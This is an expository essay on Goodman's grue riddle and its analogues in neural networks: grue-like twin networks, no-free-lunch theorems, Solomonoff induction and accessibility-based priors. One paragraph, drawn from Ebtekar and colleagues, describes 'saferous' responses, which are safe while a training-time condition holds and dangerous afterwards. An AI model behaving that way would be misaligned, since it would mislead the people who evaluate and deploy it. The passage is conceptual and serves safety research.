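# Goodman's new riddle of induction and neural networks that agree on their training data

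## Goodman's riddle and its translation to neural networks

The new riddle of induction is a problem about how to generalize from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first posed it in 1946 and gave it its familiar form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people conclude that all emeralds are green. Goodman pointed out that the same observations fit another generalization just as well, on which emeralds that turn up after a certain date will be blue. He asked what separates the generalization people accept from the one they reject, since the observations fit both.

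Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, raise the same problem. Engineers train a network on a finite set of examples and then use it on inputs outside that set. Two networks can compute *rival functions*, which agree on every training input and differ on at least one other input. Since the examples do not determine which rival training will produce, something else must, which raises the question of whether that other factor gives us a reason to trust the result.

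The older problem of induction comes from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no argument can show that inductive inference will not lead people astray. Goodman agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that he dismissed the demand for such a guarantee as a pseudo-problem because deductive logic cannot meet it either. Even a person with no doubts about induction still faces the new riddle, because they have to know which regularity to extend.

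### Grue and bleen

A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before some future time T, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before T. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and someone observes it before T, or if it is green and nobody observes it before T. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined yesterday is grue and remains grue after T, while a stone first dug up after T is grue only if it is blue.

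Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. In a record of these observations, each entry, such as "emerald found in Colombia, green", can be rewritten with "grue" in place of "green", and the new entry is true exactly when the old one is. So if the observations support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first generalization predicts that an emerald first observed after T will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Each choice of T gives a different version of grue, so there is no limit to the number of such rivals.

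The green and grue hypotheses both have the form "all A are B", so their logical form can't show what might be wrong with the grue hypothesis. Goodman gave plainer examples of the same problem. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper conducts electricity. But a man in a certain room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that all men in the room are third sons, although the two claims have the same grammar and the same formal relation to their instances. Philosophers call a generalization *lawlike* if its instances can support it, and something other than its logical form must make it lawlike.

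A better suspicion falls on the date. The definition of "grue" contains a reference to T and the ordinary meaning of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap, the logical empiricist whose work on confirmation Goodman knew well, proposed in 1947 to admit purely qualitative predicates to induction and to keep out those whose definitions refer to particular times or places. Goodman's answer was to run the definitions backwards. Suppose a community has "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words. Its members can define the English words as follows:

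- A thing is green if someone observes it before T and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone observes it before T and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue.

Both definitions are correct, because "green" applies to the same objects as "grue" among things observed before T, and to the same objects as "bleen" among all other things. The definitions are symmetric because the same operation translates in both directions. Exchanging green and blue for everything not observed before T, and leaving the rest alone, turns the English pair of words into the odd pair, and repeating the exchange restores the English pair. The other community's dictionary therefore mentions T in its definition of "green".

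Goodman also doubted that anyone can tell whether a predicate is "qualitative" except by asking whether it works well in induction, which is what the test was supposed to explain. A predicate can also refer to a particular time and still be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that belongs to sound cosmology.

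Frank Jackson proposed another solution in 1975, which Dorst (2014) sets out in detail in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. If nobody had observed the examined emeralds before T, they would still have been green, since looking at a stone does not colour it, and so they would not have been grue. On Jackson's proposal, this disqualifies the grue hypothesis. A speaker of the grue language will object that the stones would still have been *grue*, and hence blue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* distinguishes two versions of this objection and argues that both fail. Even so, Jackson's test relies on the knowledge that an emerald's colour does not depend on when people look at it, and people learned that by induction. The test can therefore show how to project once many earlier projections have succeeded, but it does not explain how the first ones were possible.

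### Goodman's rules of projection

Goodman's own solution, in chapter IV of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, starts from how people have used predicates in the past. To *project* a hypothesis is to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. A predicate is *entrenched* to the degree that people have projected hypotheses that use it, or that use another predicate true of the same things. "Green" is well entrenched. "Grue" is barely entrenched because, although philosophers often write about it, hardly anyone has used it to form a serious expectation about an unexamined stone.

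Goodman counts the record of other predicates true of the same things because he held that, in a sense, the class of things a word picks out becomes entrenched, rather than the word itself. The French "vert" shares the record of "green" so far as the two words cover the same objects, and a newly coined synonym would immediately be as well entrenched as the word it replaced.

Entrenchment enters late in the procedure, as a tie-breaker. Goodman first asks how a hypothesis stands towards the evidence, and uses three terms:

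- A hypothesis is *supported* if it has positive instances: someone has found at least one green emerald.
- It is *violated* if it has a negative instance, such as a red emerald.
- It is *exhausted* if no undetermined cases remain. Once every marble is out of the bag and on the table, "all the marbles in this bag are red" leaves nothing to project.

Only supported, unviolated and unexhausted hypotheses are candidates. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both qualify, and they conflict. A hypothesis *overrides* a conflicting one if its predicate on one side of the "are" is much better entrenched than the other hypothesis's, and its predicate on the other side is at least as well entrenched. Both hypotheses use "emeralds", and "green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue hypothesis.

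A hypothesis is then *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is *unprojectible* if it fails any of the first three conditions or is itself overridden. When two conflicting hypotheses both meet those three conditions and neither is overridden, Goodman called both *nonprojectible*. For example, an explorer might have found that every bird examined so far flies and that no animal examined on a certain island does. The two generalizations then give opposite predictions about the first bird found on the island. "Bird", "flies" and "animal on this island" are all ordinary predicates, so there may be no large difference in entrenchment to decide between the generalizations. In that case the rules give no prediction, and the explorer has to wait and see whether the bird flies.

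These rules leave room for new scientific terms, which have no record of past projection, in two ways. First, an unfamiliar predicate is ruled out only if it conflicts with a better entrenched rival. Second, a predicate can inherit entrenchment from what Goodman called a *parent*, a higher-level predicate that applies to collections, including the collection of things the lower predicate picks out. Few people have ever projected "marble in bag B", where B is a particular bag, but its parent "bagful of marbles" is well entrenched and applies to the contents of B. A predicate that picks out a dozen marbles chosen at random from a dozen countries has no comparable parent, so it is less entrenched than "marble in bag B", even though both have almost no record of their own.

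Parents also allow one hypothesis to support another. Suppose bag B comes from a stack of bags, and a person has emptied several others and found that each held marbles of a single colour, which differed from bag to bag. The person now draws one red marble from B. "All the marbles in B are red" has only one instance in its favour, but it is a reasonable bet because the hypothesis that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour supports it. That hypothesis is an *overhypothesis* of the one about B. It describes the kind of regularity to expect in bags from this stack but not the colour of any particular bag, which a single marble is enough to indicate.

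Even with overhypotheses, Goodman's theory depends on which predicates people have projected in the past. Someone could replace "uniform in colour" with a grue-like counterpart that the emptied bags satisfy equally well, and we would again have to choose the better entrenched predicate. But the hierarchy means that a record of projection at one level can guide projection at another level where there is almost no record.

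### Is entrenchment an accident?

Most philosophers have found this unsatisfying. A word's record of use depends on what interested people, what they traded and which names they inherited. Dorst reports the common complaint that such a history is too much a matter of chance to support an inductive logic. According to this complaint, if people had grown up with "grue", they should have expected blue emeralds under the same rules. Dorst also observes that critics have seldom developed the complaint into a rigorous argument.

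Some critics did argue in detail. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane (1965) gave counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts on which it depends. Goodman replied seven years later in *On Kahane's Confusions* (1972). Andrzej Zabludowski attacked the rules in a series of papers that began in 1974, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied. The example of the explorer's bird helps show why the rules are hard to get right. A supported hypothesis is projectible only if every conflicting one is overridden, so a critic who can construct conflicts from equally well-entrenched predicates can make reasonable generalizations fail the test. Tighter rules for overriding can block such cases but may also block good hypotheses. These difficulties concern the wording of the theory, and the charge of accident would stand even if the wording were perfect.

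Goodman's reply to that charge begins with a distinction Dorst draws between identifying the acceptable inductions and justifying them. Goodman wanted to identify them, and thought nothing further was needed. On his view, a rule of inference is acceptable if it agrees with the inferences people accept, and an inference is acceptable if it agrees with the rules. When the two conflict, people amend whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls later named this mutual adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. So the fact that a rule describes the practice doesn't count against it, since describing the practice well is what makes it a good rule. Most philosophers want more from a justification, and think Goodman's reply answers a different question.

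Goodman also held that the alternatives to entrenchment tend to rely on it implicitly. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein had proposed in 1960 that one can paint a sample of green with a single pigment, while a sample of grue takes two, green for things seen before T and blue for the others. Goodman answered that black and white cross-hatching could stand for grue in a single picture. Anyone who objects that nobody represents colours that way is appealing to habit, and may as well appeal to the habit of saying "green". The same reply works against a wide range of proposals. One finds an odd reading of the proposed criterion that the odd predicate satisfies, and then asks what besides custom rules that reading out.

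A more constructive defence tries to show that the track record of "green" is no accident. In 2014 Dorst defined a version of grue with T set at the start of 2020. Emeralds mined since then are green, so the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue in that sense was false. The same goes for every version whose date has passed and that people can check. Perhaps "green" became entrenched because it worked, whereas the grue-like predicates would have failed.

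This argument explains why a community of grue-speakers would not have prospered, and it turns a bare count of past uses into a record of success. But it does not fully answer the riddle. Inferring that a grue-like predicate with a future date will fail because those with past dates failed is itself a projection from some members of a class to another. A person who doubts whether "green" is the right class for emeralds can also doubt whether "grue-like predicate" is the right class for hypotheses. The argument does move the choice from the colour of stones to a far more general regularity, where the alternative looks even stranger.

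Dorst takes the theory more seriously than most but ends by raising a difficulty within it. Entrenchment is a property of classes, and Goodman assumed that people can easily find out which classes earlier speakers projected. But earlier speakers applied the word "green" only to things observed before T, and those things were all grue as well as green, so it is unclear why the speakers count as having projected the class of green things rather than the class of grue things. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to get at than facts about which classes matter in nature. If that is right, a speaker's past use of a word no more determines which class the speaker was projecting than the colour of past emeralds determines the colour of future ones. Dorst compares this problem with the one Saul Kripke raised about "quus", an odd variant of addition.

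### One unit too many

The riddle does not essentially depend on time. Kowalenko (2011) writes in *Reply to Israel on the New Riddle of Induction* that Goodman meant it to cover projecting any characteristic from any realm of objects to any other, with the step from past to future as a special case. For a neural network, the first realm can be the set of training examples and the second all the inputs the network may receive afterwards.

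A neural network turns an input, which is a list of numbers, into an output through many multiplications and additions. It is made of *units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the products together with a constant called its *bias*, and passes on the result. The bias is also adjustable and is usually counted among the weights. In a ReLU network, a unit whose result is z passes on max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The *training set* is the collection of examples, each an input paired with the desired output. The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Its *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training consists mostly of computing the gradient, moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this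 many thousands of times.

Now let a ReLU network receive a description of a stone together with t, the number of the day on which someone first observed it. A positive score stands for "green" and a negative score for "blue". The training set contains emeralds from days up to and including day T, every one with the label "green", and the network gives all emeralds a score of +2 whatever the day. Add one unit that computes max(0, t − T), and let it enter the final score with weight −4. The new score for an emerald is

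score(t) = 2 − 4·max(0, t − T).

Up to and including day T, the unit outputs zero and the score is +2 as before. On day T + 1 the score is 2 − 4 = −2, and the network classifies the stone as blue. The altered network is a *grue-like twin* of the original, meaning that it matches the original on all training inputs but differs from it beyond them. The score keeps falling, to −38 on day T + 10, but another unit that adds 4·max(0, t − T − 1) holds it at −2 from day T + 1 onwards. If days are whole numbers, the network with both units makes the same predictions about emeralds as "all emeralds are grue".

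| Day of first observation | Original network | One added unit | Two added units |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − 100 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| T | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| T + 1 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| T + 10 | +2 | −38 | −2 |

More training on the same examples, or on new emeralds from before T, will not repair the twin. The added unit has a weight w = 1 from the day, a bias b = −T and an outgoing weight a = −4. The gradient for a is proportional to the unit's output, which is zero on every training example. The gradients for w and b are proportional to the slope of max(0, z), which is zero wherever z is negative. On day T itself z is exactly zero, where the function has a corner, and standard software takes the slope there to be zero too. All three gradients are therefore zero, even if the rest of the network is still making errors and changing.

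Training on an emerald from day T + 1 would switch the unit on, produce a large loss and push the weights back. But the training set would then include day T + 1, and a twin whose unit switches on one day later would fit it perfectly. Whoever builds the twin can always choose a later date, as Goodman's opponent can.

Something besides the data can remove the unit, such as *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step or, in another formulation, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Suppose each step multiplies all weights by 0.999. When the weights that give emeralds a score near +2 shrink slightly, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back. Shrinking the added unit's weights doesn't raise the loss, so they keep shrinking. Because its incoming and outgoing weights shrink together, its effect on the score for day T + 1 goes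 from −4 to −4 × 0.999²ⁿ after n steps, approaching zero as n grows. After about 350 steps, the score for that day is positive again.

Whether green is simpler than grue depends on the language in which one measures simplicity, and which of them weight decay favors depends on how the inputs and outputs are coded. Suppose the engineers had given every training emerald the label "grue", which is equally true, and had read a positive score as "grue". The plain network with its constant +2 would now predict grue, and therefore blue, after day T. The network that predicts green throughout would be the one with the extra unit, and weight decay would remove the unit that makes it predict green after day T. Engineers label stones "green" because it is the word they have, so the history of human vocabulary influences the result before training begins.

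One could also remove the day, t, from the input. A network that never receives t cannot compute the twin, so this is the engineering counterpart of banning predicates that refer to a time. It has the same drawback as the ban, since leaves do change colour with the date and a network without the date could not learn this.

### Selection, attribution and justification

The *selection question* is which of the rival functions training will produce. This is a question about causes, and we can investigate it by training networks and checking which function they learn. For the twin, the answer depends on weight decay, how the labels are coded and the starting weights, so it would be a mistake to ask simply what makes a network "choose" green. Someone added the extra unit by hand here, and a network that starts from random weights may never develop a unit placed so precisely. A learning method's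 *inductive bias*, which is unrelated to the bias of a unit, is whatever makes the method favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

The *attribution question* is which function or rule a finished network embodies. The *justification question* is which of the rival functions we can reasonably expect to be right about the world. For emeralds, mineralogy helps answer the justification question. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and no known process would make these traces act differently in stones found after day T.

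The answers can differ completely. In the network with the "grue" labels, weight decay selects the function that turns to blue. An inspector who reads the weights will correctly attribute that function to the network, but there is every reason to think the function is wrong about emeralds. When weight decay deletes the extra unit from the network with the ordinary labels, the deletion is not evidence about stones either. The outcome is good because the method's bias happens to suit the subject, and we need information from outside the method to know that it does.

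Goodman's theory was about hypotheses and evidence, and this is the main limit of the comparison with networks. The emeralds examined so far don't determine a prediction for the next one, so a further principle has to supply it. A network's finished weights, however, already fix its output for every input it can take, or the probability of each possible output if the program draws its output at random. One can therefore find out whether a network is the original or the twin by entering an emerald with the day T + 1 and reading off the score. The examined emeralds correspond to the training set, while the finished network corresponds to a person who has already decided what to predict for every future stone, even if no one has asked.

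Entrenchment has no effect on a finished network's output for a given input. The output is computed from the input and the weights, without any record of past projections, so human habits with the word "green" cannot turn a score of −2 into +2. Someone inspecting a network also has an advantage over Dorst's student of past speakers, who has only their finitely many uses to go on. The inspector can read the date at which the twin departs from the original from the bias of a single unit.

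Some of the riddle returns because real networks have far too many weights for anyone to read in this way, and people judge them mostly by tests. Good test results are a finite set of observations about the network. They fit both "it classifies emeralds correctly" and "it classifies emeralds correctly up to day T". A tester who expects the good behaviour to continue is projecting in Goodman's sense, with the network in place of the emerald.

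Two networks that compute the same function can still embody different rules, in one sense of "rule". Suppose we add to the original network two units that both compute max(0, t − T), one entering the score with weight −4 and the other with weight +4. Their contributions cancel, so the new network gives the same output as the original on every possible input. But it has a different *mechanism*, the internal computation that takes it from input to output, and a small later change to one of the two weights would turn it into something like the twin. People who ask what a network has learned often want to know about the mechanism, because they care how the network will respond to damage or further training.

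Entrenchment is most promising for the earlier question of selection, when the outcome is still open. Goodman measures entrenchment by a predicate's record of past projections. Some networks have already been trained when they start a new task, and the weights shaped by that training may make some generalizations easier to reach than others. Whether this works anything like the entrenchment of a predicate is an empirical question. The emerald network had no earlier training, and a decay rate and a choice of label determined which generalization it learned.

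## Three observations and nineteen inputs: why the data cannot choose

We can count the rival functions exactly in a small example. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that the function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and must then say where it maps 0.

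Most people would guess 0, on the hypothesis that f₁(x) = x. But another function fits the observations equally well:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) mod 19.

"Mod 19" means the remainder after division by 19, which is always between 0 and 18. The product of the three brackets is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which is 9 more than a multiple of 19, so f₂(0) = 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is a multiple of 19 only when one of the brackets is zero, so the two functions differ at all sixteen unobserved inputs.

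Each of those sixteen inputs could go to any of nineteen numbers, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ send 0 to 0, another 19¹⁵ send it to 1, and so on for every possible answer. In general, if a function has n inputs and k possible outputs, m observations leave k^(n−m) candidates, and each possible output at a given unobserved input occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them. Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. Suppose a learner starts by treating all functions as equally probable and discards those that don't fit the observations. Each answer at 0 then has a probability of 1/19, just as it had before the observations. Even after eighteen observations, each answer at the last input would still have a probability of 1/19.

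*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the same point with an example about oatmeal. On three successive mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Of the eight possible histories, any prediction rule gets all three mornings right in one, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. "Expect the same as yesterday" therefore has the same tally as "expect the opposite of yesterday". David Wolpert, who published early versions of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats all histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude only that no learning method can succeed in every situation by using data alone,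 so every such method needs an inductive bias. Some biases may still be better than others, but we can't tell which by counting functions.

### Smaller classes of functions

The learner could try to escape by considering fewer functions. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less with coefficients from 0 to 18, and those that fit the observations all have the form

x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) mod 19,

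where c is a number from 0 to 18. Setting c = 0 gives f₁ and setting c = 1 gives f₂. At 0 the formula gives 9c mod 19, which takes each of the nineteen possible values once as c varies. The restriction to cubics thus cuts the candidates from 288 quintillion to nineteen and still leaves every answer at 0 possible.

Straight lines, a₁x + a₀, form a class of only 361 functions, and f₁ is the only one that fits. Learning theory does give a reason to favour small classes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out the basic theorem. Suppose the true function belongs to a class of H functions, and the learner draws examples at random and picks any function in the class that fits them all. Then

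m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

examples are enough to keep the error rate on further inputs from the same source to at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The fewer functions there are, the smaller the chance that a bad one fits the examples by luck. Aaronson thinks this comes closer than one might have expected to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simple hypotheses.

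However, size is the only property of the class that enters the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and is the only one in it that fits. They took the leading terms of this class from f₂ after seeing where the observations fell, which feels like cheating, and the theorem does require the learner to fix the class before drawing the examples. But a learner who happened to fix this class in advance would have exactly the same guarantee as one who fixed the straight lines. Daniel Herrmann criticized the inference from this kind of theorem to Occam's razor in a 2020 article subtitled *Probably Approximately Incorrect*, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied in 2025.

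Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how such guarantees can still justify a learning algorithm. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, a set of examples and a class of functions. Empirical risk minimization, for instance, returns the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the examples. It returns f₁ when given the straight lines and f₂ when given the odd class. In both cases it does as well as one can expect relative to the class, which is a reason to minimize training errors rather than maximize them, but not a reason to choose one class over the other. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that an algorithm can be justified relative to a class, but that no class has an absolute justification.

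### Goodman's step with numbers

Surely, one might say, straight lines are simpler than cubics. Goodman's reply to the same thought about "green" carries over. Call the output y, and suppose a second team of engineers records outputs in a different code:

z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) mod 19.

The subtracted product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the second team writes down the same three observations as the first, though the codes differ at the other inputs.

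| Input x | y according to f₁ | y according to f₂ | z according to f₁ | z according to f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In the new code, f₂ is z = x and f₁ is the cubic z = x − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The class of cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ becomes the class of straight lines. The second team translates back by adding the product instead of subtracting it, so the two dictionaries are equally long.

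The two teams' training sets contain the same numbers. If both teams run the same training program with the same random choices, they get the same trained model. Suppose it outputs 0 at input 0. The first team reads this as y = 0, while the second reads it as z = 0, which means y = 9. The prediction depends on an encoding that someone chose before training, as it did with the emerald network and its "grue" labels.

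Measures of how flexible a class of classifiers is do not help here. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the standard measures stay the same when the outputs are relabeled separately at each input, in any one-to-one way. They also give a version of the problem for AI safety. Let E be a condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A system trained only on safe responses has therefore also been trained only on saferous ones.

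### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems cannot settle the choice either, even though straight lines have done better in them than cubics built around the observed points. The same count applies to a series of problems. Suppose there are N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs, and the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m. There are k^((N−m)n) ways to fill in the remaining problems, and each possible function for the next problem appears in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The proof numbers every possible function, so that a series of problems becomes a function from each problem's position to the number of its solution, and then applies the earlier theorem to that function.

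For example, suppose twenty problems, each with nineteen inputs and nineteen outputs, have all had the solution f₁. The twenty-first has 19¹⁹ possible solutions, and the first twenty results are consistent with every one of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an evolutionary version of the same story. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function, where a creature survives a day only if its function returns the right value for that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor's function is right on those three. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. If it contained more creatures with simple functions, more will get through. Natural selection can strengthen a bias the population already has but cannot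 create one.

This result sharpens the objection to defending "green" on the ground that it became entrenched because it worked. A record of successes covers only solved problems, so it can justify further use of "green" only if we already assume that success carries over from old cases to new ones. This objection does not apply to Goodman's own theory, because he never offered the record as proof of future success. The count also does not show that relying on experience is unreasonable. That conclusion would require treating all continuations as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to equal weights applies just as well at this level.

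### Weighing programs by their length

If some bias has to come first, one can at least look for a very general one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed to favour short computer programs. His method, *Solomonoff induction*, predicts the next digit of a sequence of zeros and ones, a form into which one can code most prediction problems. It uses a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program in a suitable language. Imagine feeding U a program made of coin flips. The chance that its output begins with the sequence x is

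M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print something beginning with x, leaving out programs with superfluous digits at the end. Each additional digit halves a program's weight. To predict what follows x, one compares M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of the sequence extended by a 0 and by a 1.

A predictor's loss on each digit is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the digit that came next. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Solomonoff's predictor mixes the predictions of all programs according to their weights, and its total loss never exceeds that of any one program by more than log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that program's weight. For a program with weight 2⁻⁵⁰, the difference is at most 50 bits, even over a sequence of a million digits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction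 (2011)* presents Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for induction.

But the length of a program depends on the language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) asks whether Solomonoff prediction can distinguish green from grue. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter. After ten zeros, the two machines can therefore support opposite predictions. Likewise, in the nineteen-input example, f₂ is a few symbols longer than f₁ in the y code and a few symbols shorter in the z code.

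Description lengths in two universal languages never differ by more than a fixed number of digits, because a program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter comes with it. Aaronson applies this to grue. Someone whose language has only "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" once and then reuse the definition. As problems get larger, the choice of basic words has almost no effect on whether the length of hypotheses grows moderately or explosively, unless one language can express things the other can't. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the problem. The argument concerns the length of descriptions, not the time a computer needs to run them.

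The emeralds and the nineteen inputs both involve few observations. Three observations of numbers below 19 contain about 13 bits, so a difference of a few symbols in how the hypotheses are written can decide between them. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could affect a prediction about emeralds. He thinks that "grue" goes "against the grain of the world", and that no analysis of language will explain why, since that is a question about the world.

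Defenders of Solomonoff induction also reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. With probability one, predictors that use different universal machines come to agree as the data accumulate. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, although this eventual agreement doesn't determine what to predict after three observations. The second difficulty he raises is that no computer can calculate M exactly, so anyone using the method has to approximate it.

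The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence that follows a computable rule but on which the predictor never does better than guessing. To build it, we make each digit one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Every computable approximation therefore fails to learn some computable pattern, and two approximations may fail on different ones. Neth concludes that such approximations need not converge and may even move towards complete disagreement on the same data. Defenders can therefore appeal to convergence or to approximation, but not both.

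Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that, for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine that makes the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable method until someone gives a reason to prefer one machine, and Sterkenburg observes that such reasons look very much like arguments for a particular inductive bias. I find it hard to see how the mathematics alone could favour green.

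### Accessibility and the information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no language is simplest in an absolute sense. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they propose favouring methods that are *accessible* to the learner. They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. One can point to the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, by writing a command that downloads it, or, to someone with a copy on the shelf, by saying "text of *Hamlet*". The shortest pointer depends on what the learner already has, which they call the learner's "information vantage point".

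Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer U together with a store q of existing information, such as a snapshot of the learner's disks and of the web. The predictor M_q works like Solomonoff's, except that the random programs can read q. Let x be the observed data, let μ_p be a rival predictor with program p, and let L be the total loss in bits. Then

L(M_q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

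The term I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which p shortens the description of x for someone who already has q, and c is a constant that depends only on U. A rival can therefore beat M_q by a wide margin only if its program contains information about the data that the learner's store lacks. A further theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create such information, even if it uses random numbers. The bound means that no method available to the learner would have done much better than M_q, though M_q may still predict badly.

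The proposal distinguishes f₁ from f₂ on the nineteen inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that selects f₁ after the first observation. Nobody could have singled out f₂ before seeing all three observations, because its formula contains 4, 8 and 11. A team that had always worked in the z code, and had no formula for y, would have been in the opposite position. The two cases are not symmetric, because historically no such team existed before the observations.

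This sounds much like entrenchment. In both, the learner's history, rather than absolute simplicity, decides between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Both also allow for novelty, since a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate, and a new program can be short because it calls old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that one can build a finite store into the machine, which makes M_q ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal computer. The proposal still depends on language, but the learner's history determines which language.

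Still, a predicate can be accessible without being entrenched. "Grue" is an example, because the word is common in philosophy books and a pointer to it is therefore short. Goodman's rules exclude the grue hypothesis, whereas accessibility only gives it less weight. If specifying grue and its date takes 30 more bits than specifying green, the grue hypothesis starts with about a billionth of the weight of the green one, and observing green emeralds before T will not change that ratio.

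A calculation by Ebtekar and colleagues shows the difference between having information and having learned from it. Suppose the history consists of n zeros. If the zeros are in the store and the learner begins a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however large n is. If the zeros begin the sequence that the learner is predicting, the probability of a 1 approaches zero as n grows. A vocabulary is like the store in that it makes certain hypotheses shorter to state. A record of past projections can do more, but only if the learner treats the old cases and the new one as a single sequence.

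The two ideas also have different justifications. Goodman relied on the agreement between rules and accepted practice, while Ebtekar and colleagues prove that accessible rivals can't do much better than M_q. But the proof holds for every vantage point, including that of a community of grue-speakers with its own store and its own version of M_q. If emeralds stayed green after T, the community could lose to a predictor that used "green", and according to the bound, the loss would come from information missing from the community's store. The theorem therefore gives the grue-speakers no reason to change their language before T.

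The guarantee also covers only logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by spreading its probabilities. If the learner must predict either 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which every prediction is wrong, although at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. M_q is also no more computable than M, so Neth's and Sterkenburg's objections to approximation still apply.

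For neural networks, the proposal may be most useful for describing where a bias can come from. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's vantage point consists of common computing operations, while a previously trained network's may include its training data or the resulting weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks favour short programs in this sense, though there is some evidence that untrained networks favour simple functions.

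### Measurement and sampling

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) looks to measurement for the missing constraint. He begins by generalizing grue. For any theory, however complicated, one can define a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when the theory holds. The theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as any theory could be. Each of the 288 quintillion functions in the nineteen-input example can be written this way.

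Scorzato answers that a theory must list the quantities it takes to be directly measurable. A direct measurement must yield a central value with an error bar that forms a single unbroken range, and most uses of Ξ fail this test. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they also agree about what people can measure and how precisely. The complexity of a theory is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation.

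To see how grue could fail it, imagine a scale that matches wavelength before T and swaps green and blue afterwards. An instrument reads 530 nanometres, give or take 10, when its clock is too imprecise to show whether T has passed. The result is one range around green on the ordinary scale, but on the altered scale it is either that range or a separate one around blue.

This gives a reason for treating green and grue differently that depends on which instruments are possible rather than on the length of words. People know which instruments are possible through physics, which they learned by induction. Scorzato accepts this because he wants a general rule that describes how scientists choose theories, and does not try to show that their choices will succeed. The criterion is hard to apply to the nineteen-input example, where every number is exact. Applying it would require knowing whether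 the engineers' instruments measure y or z.

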